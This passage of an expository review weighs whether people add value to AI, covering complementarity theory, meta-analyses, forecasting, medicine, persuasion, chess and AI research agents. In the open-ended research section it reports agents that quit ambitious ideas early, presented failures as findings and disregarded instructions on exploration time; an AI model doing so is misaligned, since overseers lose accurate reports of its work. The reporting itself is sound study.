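The human groups also differed more from the models than the models did from each other. On questions set aside for testing, a perfect judge choosing between the answers of a human group and either Sonnet or Google's Gemini would have scored 78% or 79%, compared with 75% when choosing between the two models. At least on these questions, people were more promising partners for an AI than a second AI was.

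Steyvers and colleagues (2022) had already studied this comparison in theory. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), the Steyvers model gives conditions under which a person and an AI do better together than several people or several AIs. This result assumes that the model's parameters are known, which would include each side's accuracy and how closely their errors are related.

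Byun and Wilder drop part of that assumption. They ask what a person can safely do with an AI's forecast when she doesn't know how accurate the AI is. If she is confident that the forecast has some value and that the AI's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers, she can adjust her forecast slightly towards the new information in the AI's and be sure of improving on average. When their errors do tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of improving only if the AI is good enough and her own forecasts are poor enough. On real forecasting and social-science questions, the errors of people and language models went in the same direction. Telling a model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the problem but didn't reliably remove it.

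This result is about uplift and not the human contribution, since Byun and Wilder compare the person using the AI with the person alone.

### Knowing which cases to override

Even if a person and an AI make different mistakes, the team has to rely on the right one at the right time. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study this by dividing a task into kinds of case. They assume that on each kind, the team's average error lies between the person's and the AI's. Under this assumption, the team can't beat both of them if one is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the person always has the same influence on the final answer.

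In the main example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease, and their error is how many grades they are off by.

| Kind of case | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Doctor's influence | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The doctor is worse than the algorithm on average, but the team beats both because the doctor has more influence where the algorithm is weak. In general, the team beats a stronger algorithm when

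Cov(v, g) > G × V

where v is the doctor's influence on a kind of case and g is the algorithm's error minus the doctor's. V is the doctor's average influence, and G is how much larger the doctor's average error is than the algorithm's. In the table, the left side is 0.175 and the right side is 0.125. If the doctor's errors were 1 and 0.5 and the algorithm's were 0.35 and 0.65, the averages would be the same and so would the right side. But the left side would fall to 0.1, and the team would do worse than the algorithm even though the doctor used it in exactly the same way.

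Donahue and colleagues also show that a team can succeed when both sides find the same kind of case harder, as long as the difference between their error rates varies enough across kinds of case. But under their assumptions, a team that beats both members on average must do worse than the person alone on at least one kind of case. In the example, patients of type 2 would have been better off with the doctor alone, whose error was 0.35, compared with 0.46 for the team. If the kinds of case correspond to groups of patients, a hospital could improve its average results while making one group's care worse.

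The assumption about each kind of case is also restrictive. It rules out the possibility that a doctor and an AI could discuss a difficult case and do better on it than either would alone.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that comparing how confident a person and an AI are is not a guaranteed way to decide which to trust. They consider yes-or-no questions where both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that when one of them gives a 70% chance of yes, the answer is yes 70% of the time. Any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into one answer does worse than the *less* accurate of the two in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same side. This includes averaging the probabilities and following whoever is more confident.

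An invented example shows why. A doctor is 80% sure about each of 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, so she is perfectly calibrated. An AI agrees with her on 75 patients, and they are right about all of those. All 20 of her errors are therefore among the other 25, where she is right about only five. She is still 80% sure about each of those 25, but she should nearly always defer to the AI when they disagree.

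A team can still beat both of its members, but the theorem shows that nobody can guarantee this from the two probabilities alone. A hospital with records of past disagreements and who turned out to be right can learn when to trust the doctor. This takes longer with a very accurate AI, because a thousand answers from a 99% accurate AI contain only about ten errors to learn from. Records don't guarantee success either. Shi and colleagues fitted rules for choosing between people and models on one set of questions and tested them on others. Across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, even the best rule for each combination averaged slightly below the better single source.

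Peng and colleagues allow one kind of collaboration that is always safe. The AI decides by default, and a person with calibrated judgement overrides it only when she is completely certain. This makes w zero in the override formula, so any error she catches is a gain. Being 95% confident isn't enough, because she may be much less reliable when the AI disagrees with her.

### Information the AI lacks

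A doctor who has talked to a patient may know something that isn't in the medical record. To test whether such knowledge is useful, a researcher can take cases that look identical to the AI and see whether the person's judgement still predicts the outcome. According to Peng and colleagues, Alur and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding cases that one side can't tell apart, so that the other side's judgement can help.

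Suppose an AI gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The AI classifies them all as healthy and is right about 70. A doctor who has met the patients suspects that 40 are ill. Of those 40, 24 are ill, compared with six of the other 60, so she knows something that the AI doesn't. Following her judgement gets 78 patients right, eight more than the AI. She corrects 24 of the AI's 30 errors and wrongly overrides 16 of its 70 correct answers, so in the override formula c is 24/30 and w is 16/70. Their ratio is 3.5, above the 2.3 needed at 70% accuracy.

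But extra information isn't always enough to improve on the AI. If she suspects illness in 40 patients and 16 of them are ill, compared with 14 of the other 60, her judgement still predicts illness. Yet following it would diagnose only 62 patients correctly, eight fewer than the AI. Her suspicion raises a patient's chance of illness from 30% to 40%, which might justify another test but not a change of diagnosis.

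Two separate pieces of information can also be worth more together than either is alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one judgement is available and it is positive, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both are positive and rely on independent evidence, the chance is 83%.

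That calculation would be wrong if the doctor and the AI had both read the same blood test. The AI's agreement would partly repeat evidence the doctor had already counted, so a doctor who treated it as independent would be too confident. Amin and colleagues study how this mistake affects a team. They assume that information comes in many small pieces and define the overlap as the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. A person who allows for the overlap perfectly never does worse than the AI, and does better whenever she has information it lacks. If she ignores the overlap, she eventually does worse than the AI as it improves.

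Their formulas show when a person improves on a stronger AI. The table assumes that what everyone knows beforehand is as informative as what the person adds. Information here is the inverse of the variance of the errors, and the amount the person adds is set to 1.

| Share of the AI's information that the person already has | How informative the AI must be to beat the team |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 |
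| 25% | 2.6 |
| 45% | 1.5 |
| 67% | 1.1 |

If the person has a tenth of the AI's information, the team does worse than the AI alone only once the AI is nearly six times as informative as she is. If she has two thirds of it, the AI only has to be slightly more informative than she is. At this 67% overlap, a team with a weak AI also does worse than she does alone, so the team is the best choice only when the AI is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as informative as she is. Above an overlap of 75%, the team is never the best choice.

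These numbers depend on people never learning to allow for the overlap, and on the overlap staying the same as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues think the second assumption is reasonable while the AI draws on the same sources. If the AI began listening to the doctor's conversations with patients, it could get much of the information that only she had before.

### Beyond accepting or overriding

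A team's answer may differ from both the person's and the AI's, an observation that *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) credits to Hemmer and colleagues (2025). If a doctor suspects flu and an AI suggests pneumonia, talking it through might lead the doctor to a third diagnosis. Any such success when the AI was wrong counts toward c, but the person's solo answers would not predict that success.

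People and AI can also divide the parts of a task between them. Imagine a job that requires a calculation and a phone call to a supplier, and succeeds only if both go well. The AI gets 95% of calculations right and 70% of phone calls, while a person gets 60% of calculations right and 90% of phone calls. If success on one part doesn't affect the other, the AI completes 66.5% of jobs alone and the person completes 54%. If the AI does the calculations and the person makes the calls, they complete 85.5%. The person raises the stronger AI's completion rate by 19 percentage points without having to spot any of its mistakes, but they need to know beforehand who is better at each part.

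Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than 100 experiments and found only three that assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In over 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

A team can also give the person's judgement to the algorithm and let the algorithm decide. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) describes work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients' risk of having to return to hospital. The best human expert did significantly worse than the algorithm, yet the algorithm became more accurate when the researchers added the experts' intuition to its inputs. Saghafian is describing his own laboratory's work, so independent confirmation would be useful. The result is plausible because an algorithm with enough past cases can learn how much weight an expert's opinion deserves, which the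 radiologists reading knee scans had to judge for themselves.

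## What experiments comparing people, AI and teams have found

In most experiments, people do better with an AI than without one, but the team does worse than whichever of the two is better alone. This was true of the older systems that researchers tested up to 2023, and on average it is still true of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. But the results vary widely between tasks, and few experiments have used models close to today's best.

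### The 2024 meta-analysis

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many of the experiments had several conditions, so they provide 370 comparisons of a person alone, an AI alone and a team.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error or quality. To average them, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. For synergy, the formula is roughly

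g = (T − max(H, A)) / SD

On average, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (synergy g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but people did better with the AI than without it (uplift g = +0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Neither result is likely to be chance. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, if the better of the two scored 80 alone, the team would score 77.7, and people would gain 6.4 points from working with the AI.

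Because g depends on how much scores vary, the same two-point loss counts as a larger effect when everyone scores about the same than when scores vary widely. A hospital therefore can't tell from a g of −0.23 how many diagnoses it would get wrong.

The average synergy also differs sharply between kinds of experiment.

| Comparisons | Average synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
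| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most for whether people can stay useful. The team usually beat both the person alone and the AI alone when the person was stronger, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Even then, people did much better with the AI than without it, with an uplift of +0.74.

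Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Their example is the experiment with hotel reviews and birds from the opening section, which used the same interface and the same pool of participants for both tasks. People raised the AI's score on the birds, a task they did better than the AI, and lowered it on the reviews, where the AI was better. On the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI mistakes. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

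Some of the measured loss may come from the way synergy is calculated. If a person and an AI both have a true score of 70, and chance moves each measured score by about three points, the higher of the two will average about 71.7. A team with the same true score will seem to lose 1.7 points. But this only matters when the person and the AI score close to each other, so it can't explain large losses in experiments where the AI was far ahead.

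The gain on creative tasks is much less certain than the loss on decisions. It comes from only 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think teams may do well on these tasks because making a picture or a document takes both an idea, which the person can supply, and a lot of routine filling-in, which the AI can do.

Most of this evidence predates current models. The search for studies ended in June 2023, and the experiments mainly used systems that classify things or predict numbers. Researchers chose the tasks, which may not resemble the ones people use AI for at work.

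### The same comparison with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis using only experiments with generative AI. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and selecting papers and extracting the numbers. The analysis covers 420 papers, with 1,955 comparisons between people with and without AI.

The average uplift was +0.53 and the average synergy was −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so the newer one is close to an independent replication. Its synergy estimate doesn't show that teams are getting worse, because its interval overlaps with the older one. When the researchers left out the experiments with unusually extreme results, the average synergy was still negative but smaller, at −0.20.

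Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 of the 451 experiments, could measure synergy, because the other experiments did not test the AI alone. Those 54 may not be typical. For instance, researchers might test the AI alone mainly when they suspect it will perform best, which would make teams look worse than they usually are.

Teams did better on both uplift and synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The older meta-analysis had only four comparisons of that kind. Their average synergy was +0.22, with an interval (−0.42 to +0.87) too wide to show much. The newer result fits the earlier example in which an AI does the calculations and a person makes the phone calls. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the patterns may be due to chance. They call these findings exploratory.

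OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the papers for the meta-analysis, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked samples of 30 at each stage. The two models agreed on 83% of decisions about which full papers to include, and Claude found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes it rechecked. The human researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage, but they describe this as a sanity check. Two models can make the same mistake, so a larger audit by outsiders would help establish whether AI agents can be trusted to run a meta-analysis.

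A bigger worry about the uplift figure is that smaller experiments reported larger gains. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results aren't published. If that happened here, the true uplift is below +0.53. The synergy estimate showed no significant sign of this problem.

The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so the AI that read the papers was almost certainly more capable than the AI most participants used.

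### Whether people had a chance to learn

A person who is new to an AI can't know when it tends to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments gave people no chance to learn this. They checked the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis for outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after each case. Only ten of the studies provided it. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

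Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without feedback. They also separated out the experiments in which the AI explained its answers.

| Comparisons | Number | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

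A credible interval is the range where the true value probably lies, according to the statistical model. Both positive estimates have intervals that include zero, so the data don't establish that teams with feedback beat their better member. There is stronger evidence that synergy differed between experiments with and without feedback. Among experiments with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Among those without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

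This makes sense if people use feedback to check explanations. An explanation might draw a doctor's attention to a shadow on a scan. If she later learns that such shadows are usually harmless, she can discount the AI's advice the next time it mentions one. Without feedback, a convincing explanation of a wrong answer may make her more likely to accept it.

However, the promising result depends on 24 comparisons, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may therefore differ from the others in other ways. For example, researchers can only give immediate feedback on tasks with a clear right answer, and people may be better at correcting an AI on those tasks anyway. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each study feature recorded in the 2024 meta-analysis, one at a time, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded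 features.

What people learn also matters. In three studies with records of each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more often when they had useful information about it. That would reduce a team's losses, but deferring more often can't make the team better than the AI. But most studies report only an average over all cases, including early ones, when participants had learned little, so feedback could help more after long practice than these figures suggest.

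Even if feedback works, people in many jobs don't get it. A doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home. Even a chatbot's long explanation of its answer isn't a substitute for feedback, because the explanation may be wrong in the same way as the answer.

### Forecasting which projects will raise money

Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, describes an "augmentation trap" in which adding people's judgements to an AI's forecasts made the forecasts worse. The claim comes from a contest to predict how much money 30 technology projects would raise on Kickstarter, a site where the public helps fund new products.

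People and models made all their forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, so no model could have memorised the results. They read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of projects. The 346 people with management experience each compared a few pairs, and the researchers pooled these comparisons into a single ranking. Three people with business-school training and experience in fields such as investment banking each ranked all 30 projects.

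The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the amounts the projects actually raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than guessing. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The three experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' pooled ranking scored 0.19. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best expert's gave 0.67, lower than Gemini alone.

The researchers combined finished human and AI rankings using standard rules that gave both equal weight, which will often reduce accuracy when one forecaster is weaker. Nobody worked with an AI or saw its forecast. The contest therefore supports a narrower claim than that of Csaszar, one of the researchers, who concluded that "if you include a human in the mix, performance decreases." An expert who could question Gemini's reasoning, or a rule that gave the expert less weight, might have done better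 or worse.

Giving everyone the same 500-word summary also removed one of the main reasons to involve a person, which is that an investor can often meet the founders or try the product. The contest shows who makes better use of the summary, but not necessarily who would make better investments.

With only 30 projects, the results are also uncertain. Even Gemini's lead over the best expert fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of about 20 models, and nobody knew in advance that it would be. Anthropic's Claude models, which did well on most common benchmarks, ranked near the bottom. A company that picked one of them might have had more to gain from an expert's opinion.

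The choice of score matters here as well. The managers' pooled ranking was poor overall, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects. The best expert's top five raised only 50% as much. Someone choosing five projects to back would have done better with the managers' pooled ranking, even though the expert's full ranking was more accurate.

### Physicians with language models

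Physicians are a better test of whether people can help a strong AI, because they know far more about the task than most participants in these experiments. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians who assess skin conditions each made 16 paired decisions with the help of a language model that cited its sources. The model's answer or citations were wrong for some questions, which the study invitation didn't mention. The physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

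The model was right on 86.4% of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample. By the override formula, a physician working with an AI that accurate has to correct at least 6.4% of its errors for every 1% of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones, or she will do worse than the AI alone. Relying on the model when it is wrong makes this harder, because she leaves those errors uncorrected. The physicians' gain is an uplift over working without the model, so it doesn't show that they did better than the model alone.

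Trials of physicians are often too small to detect a modest human contribution. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a randomized trial for which the researchers calculated that they needed 35 physicians per group, which is enough to detect a 16-point difference between physicians with and without the model, given how much their scores vary. Even if the researchers knew the AI's own score exactly, with 35 physicians they could reliably detect a human contribution only if it was about 11 points or more in either direction, and a hospital would care about a much smaller difference.

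Better evidence that physicians still add something comes from combining their diagnoses with the AI's after both have worked independently. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that an international team got the most accurate open-ended diagnoses, made without a list of diseases to choose from, by combining human expertise with AI models. The AI and the doctors made different mistakes.

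This is the opposite of the Kickstarter result, although both studies combined independent judgements. The likeliest reason is the quality of the human judgements. Doctors know a lot about disease, whereas two of the four human rankings of the Kickstarter projects were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Berger and colleagues write that synergy is well documented whenever researchers combine independent judgements statistically. The Kickstarter contest suggests that this needs a qualification: the human judgements have to contain useful information that the AI's don't, and the rule has to give them a sensible weight. (Ralf Kurvers worked on both the diagnosis study and the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, so they aren't entirely separate lines of evidence.)

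Hospitals may benefit from recording a doctor's diagnosis before showing her the AI's, so that the two opinions stay independent.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive humans and AI are in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated topic.

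| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual persuader reliably beat the AI, even though all the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

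In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had previously raised money for the same charity.

These experiments show that A is greater than H, but they don't measure T, because no one could use AI during a conversation. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent it. The coached debaters came closest to being a team. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. But they then had to write alone, and the improvement from coaching, about one point, was not statistically significant.

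The AI's lead came from the length and speed of its replies, which averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that a person on a team with the AI who could send its text would gain most of its advantage immediately, but she would have to avoid slowing it down.

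She could still improve the conversation in a way that this score wouldn't measure. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. An editor who deleted the AI's false claims might therefore make the conversation less persuasive. If she were judged only on how far people changed their minds, her contribution would be negative, even though most of them would presumably prefer not to be misled.

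These results also come only from strangers exchanging text. A doctor or friend whom the listener already trusts, or someone speaking face to face, might do better than any of the human persuaders here. The effects also faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

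### Open-ended research

AI has done much worse at research that has no fixed score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model and further credits for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

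They rejected both, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also started with ideas similar to the original researchers'. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

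AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think this was partly because the reviews listed fatal problems next to trivial ones and the agents treated them as similarly important.

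This suggests that a person could help a lot in little time. A researcher who spent ten minutes on the second day telling the agent that its dataset was too small to show anything might have saved the next four days. But this is a guess, because Kirgis and colleagues did not test a person and an agent working together. The agent might have followed the advice badly, as it did with explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

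These results call for caution. Only two papers were reviewed, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Each reviewer had also already answered the same question in their own way, which could have made them harsher. Their complaints were specific and severe enough that bias seems unlikely to explain the rejections. One further run with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, but newer models have since surpassed both. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve, and they were wrong. Predictions about which parts of research AI will keep failing at could also be wrong.

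In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) asked groups to assess whether published findings in quantitative social science could be reproduced. Some groups worked without AI, some worked with its help, and in others the AI led, working largely autonomously. The AI-led groups reproduced 37% of the findings. The AI-assisted groups did better than that, but they did no better than the groups without AI and tended to catch fewer major errors than those groups did.

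The human contribution was therefore clearly positive, while the uplift was roughly zero. The meta-analyses usually found the reverse when the AI was stronger than the people. Here the people supplied nearly all of the team's success, and the AI may have distracted them from noticing serious mistakes. An AI that reproduces 37% of findings could still be useful for papers that nobody would otherwise check.

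CentaurEval's programming tasks also showed a large human contribution, but its designers had deliberately kept tasks that the AI failed.

### The results side by side

The table lists the studies that reported comparable scores. A blank means the study didn't measure that arm on the same scale. Units differ between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row. For the Kickstarter forecasts, H is the best expert's score, and T comes from combining two finished rankings, not from a team working together. For the elite debaters, H is their score before coaching.

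| Task | Year | AI | H | A | T | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 2020–23 | Older classifier | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 2020–23 | Older classifier | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Programming tasks chosen because AI failed them | 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% | Luo and colleagues |
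| Ranking Kickstarter projects (correlation) | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.67 | Michigan Ross |
| Changing political attitudes (points) | 2025–26 | Several leading models | 8.3 | 12.9 | | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Raising donations (pence out of £1) | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 21.3 | | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Reproducing social-science findings | 2026 | General-purpose language models | Similar to T | 37% | Higher than A | Brodeur and colleagues |
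| Answering open-ended AI research questions (score out of 6) | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | | 2 and 1 | | Kirgis and colleagues |

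## The argument that AI will come to outperform the teams

In most experiments where the AI was already stronger than the person, the team did worse than the AI alone, and AI keeps getting stronger. This suggests an argument against team evaluation:

1. On any given kind of task, AI working alone keeps improving.
2. As it improves, a person has less room to add anything.
3. People also bring mistakes, delay and cost.
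4. The human contribution therefore eventually falls to zero or below, a point called the crossover.
5. A test meant to promote augmentation then becomes evidence for automation.

UX Tigers, a website about design, has published an argument that AI alone already outperforms human-AI teams on many tasks. According to this argument, most workers, including skilled professionals, now make the result on those tasks worse by taking part, though exceptional people may still help. This claim goes beyond what the experiments show.

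Kulveit and colleagues reply to six objections, but not to this argument. The six are that testing people is expensive, that it isn't pure AI research, that the field of human-computer interaction already covers it, that people vary too much, that good collaboration is subjective, and that no single framework fits every kind of collaboration. In their abstract, Haupt and Brynjolfsson say that team tests can be more challenging than existing ones, but they don't consider what happens if the person's contribution stops helping. The barriers listed on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page are mostly practical, such as cost and reproducibility.

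### How well the steps hold up

AI has kept improving on tasks that researchers can score. GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026, but it solved almost none of the open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. Both tests cover advanced mathematics, so the date at which AI overtakes the teams depends heavily on how broadly one defines a "kind of task".

When a score has a maximum, an AI that gets closer to it leaves less room for a person to help. A business's profit has no maximum, so a person's contribution can grow as the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes $10,000 a month running a shop, and a person's advice raises this by 5%, or $500. If a better AI makes $100,000 and her advice still adds 5%, she now contributes $5,000. But the better AI may already do everything she would have suggested.

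Even a highly accurate AI may leave many errors to correct. An AI that reads 10,000 invoices with 90% accuracy makes 1,000 errors. If a company trusts a 99% accurate AI with a million invoices, that AI makes 10,000 errors, ten times as many, although a checker has to read 100 invoices on average to find one.

Even before the crossover, people can cost more than they save. Suppose each wrong invoice costs a company $20, and a checker who costs $1 per invoice corrects half the AI's errors without adding any. If the AI gets 20% of invoices wrong, her corrections save the company $2 per invoice. If a newer AI gets 8% wrong, they save only 80 cents, so the company is better off without her even though she still raises accuracy by four percentage points.

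Amin and colleagues prove a formal version of the claim that teams are useful only for a limited time. In their model, a team can beat both of its members only if the AI, as it improves, becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace her. If she already has less than half of the AI's information, even a weak AI helps, and the team stays ahead until the AI is good enough to replace her. But the AI reaches that point only because people in the model don't account for how much of its information they already have.

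The human contribution can be negative only if people also keep interfering when they could accept the AI's answers, and they often do interfere. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its predictions as independent of their own judgement.

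The last step of the argument, that a negative human contribution is a case for automation, requires a study arm in which the AI works alone. Most uplift studies don't have one, so they wouldn't show when the AI alone starts to outperform the team.

### Chess, from León to the amateurs' victory

Chess is the best-documented case of people working with machines as the machines went from weaker than top players to much stronger than any person. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in 1985, shortly before he became world champion, and winning every game. He lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and in 2003 he tied matches against two programs running on commercially available servers. He writes that these contests held little interest after 2004 because the computers had become too strong.

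Kasparov also had the idea of pairing people with computers. In 1998, he and Veselin Topalov played a match of what they called Advanced Chess in León, Spain, in which each could consult a PC. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov explains that the computers kept both players from making tactical blunders, which cancelled out his advantage in calculation. With only six games, the result could also have been luck. Neither player faced a computer playing alone, so the match couldn't show whether a person with a computer plays better than a computer alone.

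A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two versions of the supercomputer Hydra were expected to do very well, but both went out early, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers. In the final, they beat a team that included the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov by 2½ to 1½.

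Some of the grandmasters in the tournament had ratings about 1,000 points higher than the amateurs'. By the standard rating formula, a player that much weaker should expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003

points per game, or about one point in 300 games. The amateurs' strength without computers was therefore almost no guide to how well they would do with them.

They explain their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, analysed them separately, and compared the assessments of different programs. They knew how each program judged certain types of position, and they had prepared their openings extensively. In the third game of the final, they played a pawn move that Stephen had found in a correspondence game months earlier. On move 23, they rejected the move that nearly every program preferred.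 A few moves later, one of their programs still rated Dobrov's position as slightly better, but they won.

Kasparov concludes that a good way of working with computers mattered more than chess skill or computing power. The tournament is good evidence that skilled users could improve on the programs of 2005, but not of how much. A knockout involves few games, and nobody entered the same three computers without the amateurs. Hydra's failure is also ambiguous, because one version played without human help and the other with it, and neither reached the quarter-finals.

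### The disputed date of the crossover

The second tournament, in 2006, went better for the machines. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that the winning team ran Hydra. In another article, ChessBase describes chess programs dominating the event while their operators either didn't intervene or coordinated several programs. ChessBase assumes that Zor_champ's operator coordinated several.

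People then did better again in the sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports that Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta won the final, while a computer with 32 processors came sixth. But Rajlich had written Rybka, a very strong chess engine, and may have had a better version than his rivals did.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) states that teams of people and machines consistently came first in the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, even though engines were already stronger than any person. This is true of the second tournament only if the winner, Zor_champ, was such a team, and the evidence that it was is an assumption by ChessBase.

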